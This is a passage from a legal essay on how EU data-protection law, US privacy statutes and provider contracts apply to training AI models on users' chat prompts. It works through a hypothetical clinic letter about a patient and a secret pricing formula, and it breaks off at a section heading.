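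Data that meet all three are safely anonymous. Data that fail one may still be anonymous, but the organisation has to investigate further.

### Applying the No Inference test to a model

Weights do not contain separate records, so No Inference is the most useful criterion for a model. The EDPB describes AI models as data that represent correlations in the original information. Someone can prompt a model with what they already know about a person and get new information about them. If that information is specific and meaningful, the model fails the criterion.

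To find out whether a conclusion relies on a person's data, the EDPB suggests comparing two versions. Let D be the training data and D′ the same data with everything about Mr Hale removed. If A is the process that turns data into a model, the comparison is between:

A(D) and A(D′)

If someone describes a man with a cough and swollen lymph nodes and both models suggest sarcoidosis, the models have applied general medical knowledge, and the answer does not show that either contains Mr Hale's data. If someone asks which illness Mr Hale has and only A(D) answers correctly, the answer depends on his data. Differential privacy relies on the same kind of comparison, but it limits in advance how much the results can differ. The EDPB's test also removes everything about the person from D′, not just one prompt.

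Deleting the log makes this comparison harder. If the original data no longer exist, the EDPB allows an organisation to show instead that the conclusion could have come from general knowledge or from information about the population as a whole. A provider could show this for the man with the cough, but hardly for a private person's diagnosis, which no textbook contains. Deleting the log, as the no-storage argument requires, can therefore destroy the provider's best evidence that its model is anonymous.

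Another example in the draft favours the provider. An organisation uses data about a company's employees to estimate their salaries, but gets only one right and cannot tell which one. The EDPB concludes that the method does not identify anyone with enough confidence to fail the test. By the same reasoning, a model that produces Mr Hale's diagnosis only once among hundreds of equally plausible wrong answers might still pass.

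As with models, if even one person is identifiable in a collection of edited chats, the GDPR applies to the whole collection unless the provider handles the anonymous part separately. Anonymising chats also counts as processing, so the provider needs a legal basis for it, and an exemption as well if the chats contain health data.

### The clinic's prompt after the names are gone

Suppose that the clinic manager's prompt contained the lines in this table, and that the provider's filter removed names and exact dates.

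| Original line | After filtering | What remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sent from the manager's account | Account ID removed | Nothing in this line |
| "Dear Mr Hale, your scan at our Northgate clinic is on 14 May." | "Dear [name], your scan at our Northgate clinic is on [date]." | Where the patient goes for treatment |
| "Mr Hale, 58, has sarcoidosis." | "[name], 58, has sarcoidosis." | His age and illness |
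| "He has had to stop conducting the town band." | No change | A fact that fits one man |
| "Scan price = cost × 1.4 + 60" | No change | The whole pricing formula |

The clinic's staff would recognise Mr Hale immediately, but they already know his diagnosis. Members of the band would also recognise him, and they might learn his diagnosis for the first time. A stranger could find the town by searching the web for the clinic, and the band's website probably names its conductor. The EDPB counts web searches as a possible means of identification, and expects AI agents to reduce the time and cost of more complicated methods. The provider's own staff could run the same search.

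The filtered text fails all three criteria. The combination of details is unique to one man, a reader can link it to the band's website, and doing so reveals a named person's diagnosis. To make the text anonymous, the provider would probably have to remove the clinic and the band as well, leaving "[name], 58, has sarcoidosis". Many people fit that description. A relative might still guess that it refers to Mr Hale, but only if they saw the text and had some reason to think it came from his clinic. In one of the EDPB's examples, a research institute relies partly on similar reasoning, because nobody likely to obtain its table of diagnoses would know which patients were included.

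Removing names still reduces what the model can learn in training. If "Hale" never appears beside "sarcoidosis", the model can't learn that link from this prompt. It might still link the illness to the conductor of the Northgate band, especially if the manager mentions him repeatedly. A filter for personal details doesn't protect the pricing formula, because the formula isn't a personal detail.

Free text such as prompts is hard to anonymise because an identifying detail can take almost any form. Stalla-Bourdillon makes this point about search logs, since searches increasingly resemble chatbot prompts, and recommends scepticism towards companies that remove direct identifiers, generalise a few other details and call the result anonymous.

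She also describes draft guidelines from the EDPB and the European Commission on the search data that large search engines must share with competitors. The guidelines would require anonymisation to protect the people who typed the searches, but would allow pseudonymisation as a minimum for other people mentioned in them. A similar rule for chatbots would protect the manager better than her patient. But the search data rule rests on a recital in the Digital Markets Act, so a provider can't simply apply it to training under the GDPR.

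### Project Lily

These difficulties also arise in practice. In September 2026, *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reported, based on leaked documents and real prompts, that OpenAI was paying hundreds of contractors to read ChatGPT conversations and rate the chatbot's replies. The contractors did not see usernames, and OpenAI said it tried to remove personal information first but acknowledged that sensitive details could still get through.

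Constantin (2026) adds in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that reviewers could see a summary of the user's memories above the prompt. The summary sometimes showed what the user had previously used ChatGPT for and where they might live. OpenAI used a model called Privacy Filter to remove personal information. On its page about the filter, OpenAI says that it can make mistakes, miss uncommon identifiers, and remove too little when context is limited.

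The line about the town band is an uncommon identifier of this kind. The memory summary can also restore context that the filter removed. If the provider deleted "Northgate" from the letter, a summary describing the user as a clinic manager in a particular town would give a reviewer much of the same information. The reports are evidence that name removal can fail, but they don't show how often a reviewer could identify someone.

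Cox asked OpenAI where it told users that people might read their chats. According to Constantin, the company did not answer before publication and later pointed to a help page. Constantin applies *EDPS v SRB* to the contractors who review chats and concludes that OpenAI's duty to inform users does not depend on whether those contractors could identify the users. The EDPB's draft also supports the conclusion that, if the contractors work on OpenAI's behalf, chats that are personal data for OpenAI are personal data for them too, even if they see no names.

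Anthropic also uses human reviewers, according to both reports. The company told Cox's outlet, 404 Media, that it does this for users who have switched the setting on and that it first removes account identifiers, as Constantin reports.

Two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action against OpenAI, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. They allege that OpenAI misled them about how private their conversations were, and that outside companies' staff read millions of chats without users' consent. This claim doesn't depend on whether the staff could identify anyone, because a person can object to a stranger reading a private conversation even if the stranger never learns who wrote it.

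Under the EDPB's draft, organisations also should not describe data as "de-identified" if people in it can still be identified. Anthropic uses the term for the chats it may keep for up to five years. Whether the term would be acceptable under the draft depends on how well the company removes the account holder's identity and details about other people, such as Mr Hale.

### The proposal to change the definition

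In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing a version of the *SRB* ruling into the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. National Law Review's *Towards a Contextual Concept of Personal Data Under the GDPR* (2026) quotes the proposed text. Under it, information would not have been personal data for an organisation that could not itself identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use. It would not have become personal data for that organisation "merely because a potential subsequent recipient" could identify the person.

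The EDPB's draft guidelines limit how much that last rule could help AI providers. Even if a provider had removed Mr Hale's name and had no reasonable way to identify him, the information could still be personal for that provider if people who could identify him were likely to receive it by using the model.

The EDPB and the EDPS opposed the change in a joint opinion in February 2026. They argued that it went beyond *EDPS v SRB* and ignored earlier judgments that had interpreted personal data broadly. The court said in *SRB* that impersonal data may become personal when an organisation makes them available to someone who can identify the people concerned.

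Lawyers at Squire Patton Boggs, writing in the National Law Review, defended the proposal's basic idea. They pointed out that the court had expressly refused to treat pseudonymised data as personal for everyone, and thought the authorities were wrong to object to the whole proposal because of its wording. They accepted that the final sentence was unclear and could weaken data protection, and suggested covering people whom a company can single out and treat differently without knowing their names.

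Stalla-Bourdillon reads the disputed passage in *SRB* more narrowly than the authorities do. She thinks it will probably matter in only a few situations, such as when data that did not originally relate to anyone become linked to a person after a planned transfer. If she is right, the passage may not always apply to a provider whose users recognise someone in a model's answer. But the provider would still have to show that it couldn't itself identify the person, which the GERS judgment suggests is difficult when the data are detailed.

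The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, rejected the Commission's definition in a document dated 20 February 2026, as Stalla-Bourdillon reports. The Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026) dates its agreed position on the data-protection changes to 21 October. That position keeps the present definition but is not yet law, because the Council and the European Parliament still have to agree on a final text. For now, providers have to apply the GDPR's existing definition as the court interpreted it in *SRB*.

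### What "de-identified" means in the United States

Some American privacy statutes exempt data that meets their definition of "de-identified." Under the CCPA, the term covers information that a business cannot reasonably use to infer information about a particular consumer or otherwise link to one. The business must also take reasonable measures to keep the data that way, publicly promise not to re-identify it, and contractually require recipients to follow the same rules.

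The filtered clinic letter would probably fail this test too, since two web searches connect it to Mr Hale. The main difference from EU law is that California makes promises a condition of de-identified status, whereas the EDPB's draft allows contract terms only as a supplement to technical protection. A provider might therefore meet California's definition and still be processing personal data under the GDPR if a recipient outside its control could identify someone.

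HIPAA offers two methods of de-identifying health records. An expert can determine that the risk of an expected recipient identifying the patient is very small. Alternatively, a clinic can remove 18 types of identifier, provided it does not actually know that the remaining information could identify the patient. These include names, most dates more precise than a year, most places smaller than a state, and any unique identifying characteristic. The US health department's example of such a characteristic is a patient being described as the current president of a state university.

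By that standard, an American clinic would have to remove the line about the town band before calling the note de-identified, but it could keep Mr Hale's age, because the list covers only ages over 89. HIPAA would then no longer apply to the note, and the clinic could paste it into a chatbot without breaking that law. HIPAA generally doesn't cover consumer chatbot providers, so they can use the word "de-identified" in a privacy policy without meeting this standard.

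## Training as a regulated use of prompts

The GDPR contradicts premise 5, under which legal duties attach only to what a provider keeps, so a provider that has deleted the log has nothing left to answer for. The GDPR's definition of processing covers collecting, altering, using and erasing personal data as well as storing them. A provider that trains on the clinic manager's prompt receives the letter, saves it in a log, filters it, calculates weight adjustments from the filtered text and deletes the log. Each of these steps is processing as long as the text identifies Mr Hale.

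The EDPB takes the same view in its opinion on AI models. It treats collecting training data, preparing it and training on it as parts of developing a model, and it expects providers to document training even when they intend the model to be anonymous. If the finished model passed the EDPB's test for anonymity, the provider could use the weights without applying the GDPR to them, but it would still have had duties under the GDPR during training.

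Those duties fall on the controller, which is the provider for a consumer account and usually the customer for a business account. But under Article 28, a processor that starts using the data for its own purposes becomes a controller for that use.

### The legitimate-interest test

Under Article 6 of the GDPR, processing is lawful only if at least one of six legal bases applies. The manager can consent to training on data about herself, but she can't consent for her patient, Mr Hale, and he has no contract with the provider. So the provider would probably rely on legitimate interests, a basis that allows processing without consent if the processing passes a three-step test.

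The provider starts by identifying its interest, which must be lawful, clearly described and real rather than speculative. The EDPB accepts that developing a chatbot to help users can qualify, so most providers would pass this step.

The second step is necessity. The provider has to show that training on the data serves its interest and that no less intrusive method would do so just as well. A model learning to tidy letters needs examples of how people write them, but it would learn as much from Mr Hale's letter if his name and illness were replaced with invented ones. The EDPB suggests replacing real names and email addresses with fake ones where the content doesn't matter, and gives the training of language models as an example. A provider might therefore be able to justify training on chats in general but not on Mr Hale's name and illness.

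In the third step, the provider weighs its interest against the interests and rights of the people in the data. It has to consider how sensitive the data are, how many people they concern, what harm could follow and how likely it is, and what people reasonably expect. The EDPB warns that mentioning a use in a privacy policy isn't enough to show that people expect it. In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the CJEU accepted that improving a product could be a legitimate interest, but doubted that this interest could outweigh the rights of Facebook's users, because Meta's processing was so extensive and users could not reasonably expect it.

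The balance can differ between two people in the same prompt. The EDPB distinguishes first-party data, which a controller collects from the person concerned, from third-party data, which it gets from someone else. The manager's details are first-party data, and she has an account, can read the provider's notices and can switch training off. Mr Hale's diagnosis is third-party data. He told his doctor about his symptoms and could hardly have expected an AI company to train on the diagnosis.

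A provider can try to improve its position in the balancing test with extra safeguards. The EDPB's examples include waiting between collecting data and training on them, so that people have time to object; letting people opt out without giving a reason; and giving people a way to report that a model has memorised something about them. These measures count in the provider's favour only if they go beyond what the GDPR requires.

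### Training as a new purpose

The GDPR also restricts an organisation's use of data for a new purpose. Unless the person consents or a law provides for it, the new purpose has to be compatible with the original one. Article 6(4) lists the factors to consider: any link between the purposes, the context in which the organisation collected the data, how sensitive the data are, the possible consequences, and safeguards such as pseudonymisation.

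The clinic collected Mr Hale's diagnosis to treat him. Tidying a letter about his next scan is close to that purpose, but improving a product for millions of other people is not. The clinic might therefore be in breach for pasting the note into a consumer account that permits training. The provider would still be responsible for its own processing.

Compatibility matters most for old chats. If the provider told users from the start that it collects prompts both to answer them and to train models, training is one of its original purposes, although the training still needs a legal basis. If it collected prompts only to answer them and decides two years later to train on them, it has to show that the new purpose is compatible with the original one or ask for consent. The manager might have pasted in the note because the provider did not train on chats at the time.

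### The ban on processing health data

Passing the legitimate-interest test is not enough to let a provider train on a diagnosis. Article 9 prohibits processing health data unless one of its own exceptions applies, and legitimate interest is not one of them. The exceptions include explicit consent and data that the person has manifestly made public, but Mr Hale has neither agreed to the training nor published his diagnosis. Another exception, for medical care, could cover the clinic's letter but not the development of a general chatbot.

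In *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* the CJEU also held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data in bulk and can't separate them at the time, the prohibition covers the whole dataset when it contains at least one sensitive item and no exception applies. Taken literally, this would be a serious problem for any provider that trains on chats, because in any large collection some users will have mentioned an illness.

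The Higher Regional Court of Cologne took a more lenient view in May 2025, when it refused a consumer organisation's urgent request to stop Meta from training AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts. It accepted legitimate interest as the legal basis. It also reasoned that, where Meta was not looking for sensitive data, the ban on processing such data would protect other people mentioned in a post only once they asked Meta to remove it. The reasoning helps providers, but the case concerned posts that anyone could read, and the court ruled in summary proceedings. A private letter about a patient is a much harder case, particularly since the patient can't ask a provider to remove data he doesn't know it has.

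### Notice and objection for someone who never used the service

The manager gets her information about training from the provider's privacy notice. Mr Hale falls under Article 14, which covers people whose data a controller obtained from someone else. The controller must normally tell them within a month what data it holds, why, and where the data came from. It is exempt if contacting them would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, but must then protect their interests in other ways, such as by publishing the information.

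A provider would probably rely on this exception, since it may know only Mr Hale's surname and illness, and finding his address would mean investigating him further. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a consultation draft, accepts that companies collecting training data from websites may not have to inform people individually if they meet the exception's conditions. The same reasoning could apply to patients mentioned in prompts. But in its 2024 opinion, the EDPB insisted that the exception applies only when a company fully meets those conditions.

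A public notice would be of little use to Mr Hale, who has no reason to read the privacy policy of a chatbot he doesn't use. He also can't use the switch that stops training, which is in the manager's account settings. He has a right to object under Article 21 when a provider relies on legitimate interests, but he has to give reasons relating to his situation, and the provider can refuse if it shows compelling grounds that override his interests. He would also have to know about the prompt, and the provider would have to find it. Once the provider has de-linked the chats from user accounts, a search for one patient's surname among millions of conversations could return many other people named Hale.

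Safeguards that require no action from Mr Hale are therefore more useful to him than a right to object. A provider could remove or replace patients' names before training, or leave out conversations that contain medical notes. Both methods make mistakes, and OpenAI acknowledges that its own filter does, but they could protect a person who never learns that the provider has his data.

### When a provider trained the model unlawfully

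Suppose a provider trains on the clinic's prompt without a legal basis. The EDPB's opinion sets out three scenarios for what happens when someone later uses the model.

In the first case, the model retains personal data and the provider that trained it also runs it. Training without a legal basis doesn't automatically make the later use unlawful. Authorities have to examine whether training and use serve separate purposes and how far the missing legal basis affects the use. If the provider relies on legitimate interests to run the model, the unlawful training counts against it in the balancing test, because people may not expect a company to keep using data that it processed unlawfully. If an authority orders the provider to erase that data, the provider can't keep using it in the model.

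In the second, the model again retains personal data, but a different company runs it. For example, a hospital group might license the model and install it on its own servers. The group would have to appropriately check how the provider trained the model, including where the data came from and whether an authority or court had found a breach. The greater the risk to people such as Mr Hale, the more thorough the check must be. A provider's declaration that it complied with the law can be evidence, but it isn't conclusive.

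In the third, the provider trains unlawfully but makes the model anonymous before anyone uses it. If it can prove the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running the model, and the earlier breach does not make its use unlawful. The GDPR would still apply to new prompts that users enter, but the breach in training would not affect whether processing them is lawful.

The third scenario is the best support for premise 5 in EU law, since anonymity separates the finished model from how the provider made it. But the authority can still act on the training and the anonymisation. It can fine the provider up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching the GDPR's basic principles. It can also order the provider to erase the training data or, if proportionate, the model. National law may add restrictions, and the EDPB points to an Italian provision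 that bars anyone from using data processed in breach of data-protection rules.

This leaves providers with a questionable incentive. A company that trained on millions of chats without a legal basis, and then proved that its model was anonymous, could keep a better product and treat the fine as a business expense. Whether that would be profitable depends on how willing authorities are to order measures beyond a fine.

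### The Digital Omnibus clause on AI training

The Digital Omnibus would also add a clause on AI to the GDPR. Under the Commission's version of the clause, Article 88c, developing and operating AI could count as a legitimate interest. Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development* explains that companies would still have to pass the necessity and balancing tests. They would also have to limit the data they use, be transparent, and give people an unconditional right to object. A separate exception to Article 9 would cover sensitive data that a company could not feasibly remove.

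Agence Europe (2026) reported that the member states' draft of 15 April explicitly rejected the clause. In the Council of the EU's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026), Denmark objected that it was difficult to see any real simplification for AI with Article 88c gone and the exception for sensitive data amended. Ireland took over the Council's presidency in July and brought the clause back as Article 88bis, which the Council included in its negotiating position of October 2026.

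Under the Council's text, as Cornelißen (2026) describes it in *Daten-Omnibus*, companies could process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without asking for consent. The balancing test would remain, because the clause refers to the provision in Article 6 that contains it. The right to object under Article 21 would apply to all AI processing, whatever its legal basis. For people whose data a company uses on the basis of legitimate interest, however, this is weaker than the Commission's version, which would let them stop the training with an unconditional objection. A company can override an objection under Article 21 if it has compelling grounds.

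The Council's exception for health data could matter more to Mr Hale. It would cover sensitive data only if a company had collected them incidentally. A company that found such data in its training data would have to delete them or, if that was technically impossible, keep them out of the model's answers and away from third parties. At present, a provider that trains on his diagnosis has no obvious exception. Under the Council's text, it could argue that it had not meant to collect the diagnosis and that its filter had missed it.

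That argument is less convincing for prompts than for web pages. A provider that invites people to paste in documents knows that some will contain medical details, so an authority might not accept that their presence was only incidental.

### Arguments over the clause

noyb's *AI* (2026), a statement by the privacy group that Max Schrems founded, calls the Council's clause a "digital expropriation". It argues that the commercial interests of AI companies would generally prevail over people's rights, even for people who were never their customers and for chats they wrote decades ago. It also points out that the safeguards the Council added, which refer to Articles 21 and 24, already apply to any processing. ETUCE's *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026), a statement by European teachers' unions, urged governments to reject the clause because it would let large technology companies train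 on the data of students and teachers.

noyb is right that the references to Articles 21 and 24 add little. Its claim that AI processing would automatically be lawful is harder to reconcile with Cornelißen's account, since a company that relies on Article 6 still has to pass the balancing test. But a law that names AI training as a legitimate interest might make authorities more reluctant to decide that test against a provider, so noyb's concern about the practical effect is reasonable.

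Some governments also object. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, reports that Spain wanted companies to still have to justify using real data. Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia argued that the GDPR should stay technology-neutral, because a law that regulates particular technologies needs amending whenever a new one appears.

Supporters mainly cite cost and competitiveness. In *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, White quotes the Irish minister Thomas Byrne, who said the whole package would reduce compliance costs and boost innovation while maintaining existing policy goals. The clause would also give companies more legal certainty. Cornelißen notes that many providers already rely on legitimate interest for training, but that this has been legally disputed.

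The clause may not be needed for this. According to the slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, the EDPB and the EDPS saw no need to add it in their joint opinion of February 2026. Agence Europe described the same authorities as in favour, provided that the law included safeguards. Both accounts could be accurate, because the authorities might accept a clause they consider unnecessary if it came with enough safeguards. The EDPB had already said in its 2024 opinion that companies could use legitimate interest if they passed the test.

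### The European Parliament's position

The clause is not yet law, and the Parliament has not adopted a position. The two members leading its work on the package disagree. Ströbele Romero quotes Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat, as saying that she accepts no compromises on data protection. Aura Salla, from the centre-right European People's Party, wants "a real deregulation agenda" and argues that Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it lets them use data.

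In June 2026 the Parliament's civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) says that the committees largely kept an earlier draft's safeguards on people's rights and automated decisions. By October, other members had proposed more than 1,500 amendments. The Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and can negotiate a final text with the Council and the Commission only after that.

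The Council is also divided. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against its position. Germany may not have been objecting to the AI clause, since Cornelißen reports that its government mainly criticised weak protection for trade secrets.

### Private messages and the chatbot Iruda

South Korea has penalised Scatter Lab for training on private conversations. The company ran apps, including Science of Love, that analysed people's relationships from the KakaoTalk messages they uploaded. It then used the messages to build Iruda, a chatbot it launched in December 2020 and withdrew within weeks after complaints about privacy and offensive answers.

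On 28 April 2021, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission imposed penalties and fines totalling 103.3 million won, then about $93,000, on Scatter Lab. It found that the company had used some 9.4 billion messages from about 600,000 people to develop and run its chatbot, Iruda, without removing or encrypting names, phone numbers and addresses. The privacy policies of the apps that collected the messages had mentioned the development of new services, but the commission decided that this was not enough, because people who wanted advice about a relationship could not have expected the company to use their messages for a chatbot.

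This finding is about purpose, and it would have applied even if Iruda had never repeated a real message. But the company also kept users' text, because Iruda's model selected its replies from a database of about 100 million sentences written by women in their twenties. The case is therefore good evidence that training can breach the law as a use of data, but it did not involve a provider that had deleted its logs.

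The messages also came from both sides of each conversation, so many of the people in the data may never have used the apps. Anyone who hadn't was in much the same position as Mr Hale. In June 2025 a court in Seoul ordered Scatter Lab to pay some of the users who had sued damages of 100,000 to 400,000 won each, or roughly $70 to $300.

### Italy's fine against OpenAI

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, temporarily stopped OpenAI from processing Italian users' data in March 2023. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about a month, then restored it after adding privacy notices and a way to object to training. In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on users' personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis, and had not been transparent enough with users. It also criticised the lack of age checks and OpenAI's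 failure to notify it of a data breach in March 2023. The Garante also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media.

OpenAI appealed, calling the fine disproportionate and almost 20 times its revenue in Italy during the period. The Court of Rome annulled the decision in March 2026, so the best-known European penalty for training on users' data is no longer an example of successful enforcement. The requirement for a legal basis still applies because it comes from the GDPR itself.

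### Changing the terms in the United States

Premise 5 is stronger under American federal law, which does not require a company to have a legal basis for every use of personal data. But the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices. In a February 2024 blog post, its staff warned AI companies that it might be unfair or deceptive to start training on customers' data and announce this only through a quiet, retroactive change to the terms.

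The post is not binding, but the FTC has applied the same principle for two decades. In 2004 it brought a case against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme. The company had promised not to share customers' information, then rented it to marketers and rewrote its privacy policy to allow this. Under the settlement, Gateway gave up the $4,608 it had earned and had to get customers' express consent before applying such changes to data it already held. In 2023 the genetic-testing company 1Health agreed to pay $75,000 over allegations that it had, among other things, changed its privacy policy retroactively.

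These sums are small, and neither case involved training a model. The principle still applies to training, because the FTC objects to a company breaking the promise under which it collected the data, and deleting the data afterwards would not undo the breach. The principle protects users less when a provider has said from the start that it trains on chats, or when it changes its terms openly and only for future chats.

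Private plaintiffs are also challenging training itself. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Mining Kids' ChatGPT Data To Train LLMs* reports on a proposed class action filed in federal court in California in October 2026. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI took sensitive data from millions of young ChatGPT users without valid consent and trained its models on it. The court has not ruled on these allegations.

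## Contracts, confidentiality and trade secrets

The clinic's pricing formula is secret but concerns no individual, so the GDPR does not protect it. The clinic has to rely on its contract with the provider, the duty of confidence and trade secret law. According to premise 6, contracts protect only the text of the formula, not what a model learned from it. That is usually wrong for a business account, because the large providers' standard contracts restrict how the provider uses a customer's content as well as how long it keeps that content. The premise is closer to the truth for a consumer account.

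### How ordinary contract terms apply to weights

Contracts with AI providers usually begin by defining the customer's data. In Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, "Customer Content" means the inputs that the customer or its users submit and the outputs that the service generates in response. The clinic's letter and the tidied version both qualify. The definition doesn't mention weights, so a provider could argue that a model trained on the letter is not customer content. But the same terms make customer content confidential information, as did an earlier version of OpenAI's *Business Terms*. If a query returns the formula, the clinic can argue that the provider still has its confidential information, whatever file it is in.

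A licence to improve services usually favours the provider. If the clinic lets a provider use its content to improve the service, it has probably agreed to training, since that is an ordinary way to improve a model. The clinic could still object if the model's output revealed the formula to a competitor, because permission to improve a product does not obviously cover revealing a customer's secrets.

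The wording of a no-training promise also matters. In its May 2025 Services Agreement for businesses, OpenAI agreed not to use customer content "to develop or improve the Services" without explicit consent. Anthropic agreed that it "may not train models on Customer Content". A provider that used a customer's formula only as a test question, to decide which of two models to release, would improve its service without changing any weights. OpenAI's wording forbids this. Anthropic's training clause arguably doesn't, although its confidentiality clause probably does.

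A provider might also have a model write pricing exercises based on the customer's formula, then train on those exercises. It could argue that it had literally trained on its own text and so kept its promise not to train on customer content. A judge could reject that argument based on the promise's purpose, but the customer would be safer with a clause that also covers material derived from its content.

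Many software contracts instead let the provider keep aggregated or de-identified data. This makes sense for statistics, such as how many letters clinics tidy each month. A provider could argue that weights are aggregated data too, because they combine the influence of millions of documents. That argument is reasonable for a general skill at writing letters, but not for weights that reproduce the formula "cost × 1.4 + 60". De-identification would leave the formula intact, as it did in the filtered letter.

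Contracts also commonly require the recipient to return or destroy confidential information. Anthropic must destroy it promptly on request, except for copies kept to comply with the law or held in automated back-ups. The back-up exception doesn't cover a model in daily use whose weights contain the formula. Under the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI must delete customer content "from its systems" within 30 days of the contract ending, unless the law requires it to keep the content or the customer has agreed otherwise.

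A contract may not clearly say whether the customer can have a personal adapter destroyed. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* allow a customer to have a model fine-tuned on its own data without breaching the training ban, if the training is solely for that customer's use. The clause classes the training data as customer content but doesn't classify the resulting model. A clinic that wanted its adapter destroyed would therefore do better to argue that the adapter contains its confidential information.

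### Zero data retention without a no-training promise

Suppose the clinic's contract promises zero data retention but doesn't mention training. The manager pastes in the formula. While preparing an answer, the provider's system calculates a gradient from her prompt and adjusts the model's weights. It deletes the prompt and the answer a second later. If the contract had promised no training, the provider would have breached it as soon as the weights changed, even if nobody could ever extract the formula.

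Suppose a provider promises zero retention, trains a model on a prompt containing a secret formula, and deletes the prompt and the response. Whether the training breaches the promise depends on what "retain" means, because the provider has kept only slightly different weights. If no query can recover the formula, the provider has a strong case that it kept its promise. If the model completes the formula on request, a court could decide that the provider retained the prompt in another form, as the Munich court did with song lyrics.

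OpenAI's use of the term "zero data retention" gives some support to the narrower reading. In August 2026 it previewed Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for misuse across a customer's related requests. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), the system would send OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal. OpenAI's staff would see the category and severity of the suspected misuse, but not the content. OpenAI considers this compatible with zero data retention, although the signal is derived from the customer's prompts, so the term evidently doesn't cover everything a provider learns from a prompt. The support is limited, however, because a severity rating reveals far less than a formula.

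A provider that promises zero retention and no training, then logs the formula for 30 days without training on it, breaks only the retention promise. Anthropic's contract allows it to keep such logs for its strongest models, which it calls Covered Models, even for customers who negotiated zero retention. Anthropic's *Covered Models* shows that 30 days was still the default for Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026. Eligible customers can have zero retention for their own internal business applications, but only temporarily, while Anthropic introduces a system that can store monitoring data in the customer's own cloud. The change Willing reported in September was therefore narrower than a general return to zero retention.

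### Current terms at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) apply to consumers outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, which have separate terms. For businesses, a newer version of OpenAI's Services Agreement took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. Its record *No Use of Customer Content for Training* shows that the clause on improving services still had the same wording in July 2026. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms* dates Anthropic's business terms to 17 June 2025, and ConductAtlas also quotes Anthropic's consumer terms. Google (2026) sets out its consumer rules in a notice for the Gemini app and has a separate page for Workspace, its office software for organisations.

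| Account | Date of terms | May the provider train on content? | Decisive words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, consumer | 1 January 2026 | Yes, unless the user opts out | "develop, and improve our Services" |
| OpenAI, business | 1 January 2026 | Only if the customer explicitly agrees | "will not use Customer Content to develop or improve" |
| Anthropic, consumer | Undated | Yes, unless the user opts out, with two exceptions | "including training our models" |
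| Anthropic, business | 17 June 2025 | No, unless the customer turns on a data-sharing programme | "may not train models" |
| Google Gemini, consumer | 26 October 2026 | Yes, depending on the user's settings | "improve our services, including machine-learning technologies" |
| Google Workspace | Undated | Not outside the customer's organisation without permission | "outside your domain without permission" |

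OpenAI's consumer opt-out covers model training, but the company's licence to "develop, and improve" services is broader, so OpenAI may be able to use an opted-out chat to improve its products in other ways. Anthropic still trains on an opted-out consumer chat if the user gives feedback on it or the company's systems flag it for safety review.

A Google user can opt out of training by turning off a setting called Keep Activity, according to an automated assessment by Terms.Law (2026). Google still keeps the user's chats for 72 hours. It can keep human-reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes them.

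Business customers have to watch for settings and instructions that count as consent. In *Clarification on Training Restriction Clause in GCP Terms*, Google Cloud user msamo quoted a clause that bars Google from training on customer data without "prior permission or instruction", and asked how to check whether they had ever given permission. If one employee's click can count as permission, a business needs to control who can change the setting.

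Even a clear breach may bring little in damages. OpenAI's consumer terms exclude lost profits and cap its liability at $100 or the previous 12 months' fees, whichever is greater, as far as the law allows. Anthropic's business terms also exclude lost profits and cap liability at 12 months' fees. OpenAI's May 2025 business agreement allowed claims for lost profits after a breach of confidentiality, but kept a 12-month cap unless the company had been grossly negligent or had acted wilfully. A clinic that paid $100 a month could normally recover no more than $1,200, however valuable its formula. A court order to stop using the formula might be worth more, and Anthropic's terms allow customers to seek one.

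### What six developers tell consumers

In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues compared the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They collected 28 documents by starting with each company's main policy as of May 2025, following its links, and opening accounts to find the notices users see. They coded the documents by hand, using categories based mainly on California's privacy statute, and a second team member reviewed each person's coding.

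The researchers concluded that all six companies appear to train on consumers' chats by default. This includes Anthropic, which still asked users to opt in when the researchers collected the documents but announced a change to that policy before they published. The evidence on Amazon is weaker. Its written policies didn't cover the subject, so the researchers relied on a notice in its Nova chatbot, and their comparison table lists Amazon's practice as "Not Specified". The study's text also says Google gives no clear way to opt out, but the table records an opt-out.

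Microsoft excluded the contents of uploaded files from training, while Google reserved the right to use them. The manager's formula might therefore have been safer with Microsoft in an attached file than pasted into the chat. The companies typically excluded enterprise customers' data from training altogether. King and colleagues call this a two-tiered system, in which paying organisations get privacy by default, while consumers have to ask for it or cannot have it.

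Only Microsoft described removing specific kinds of personal detail, such as names, phone numbers and addresses, from chats before training. OpenAI (2025) describes similar masking in a summary of its safeguards but doesn't mention business secrets.

The study examined published policies, so it can't show what the companies actually did with chats. It also reveals little about how the companies treat trade secrets, because its categories are based on a law about personal information.

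### Why confidentiality restricts use

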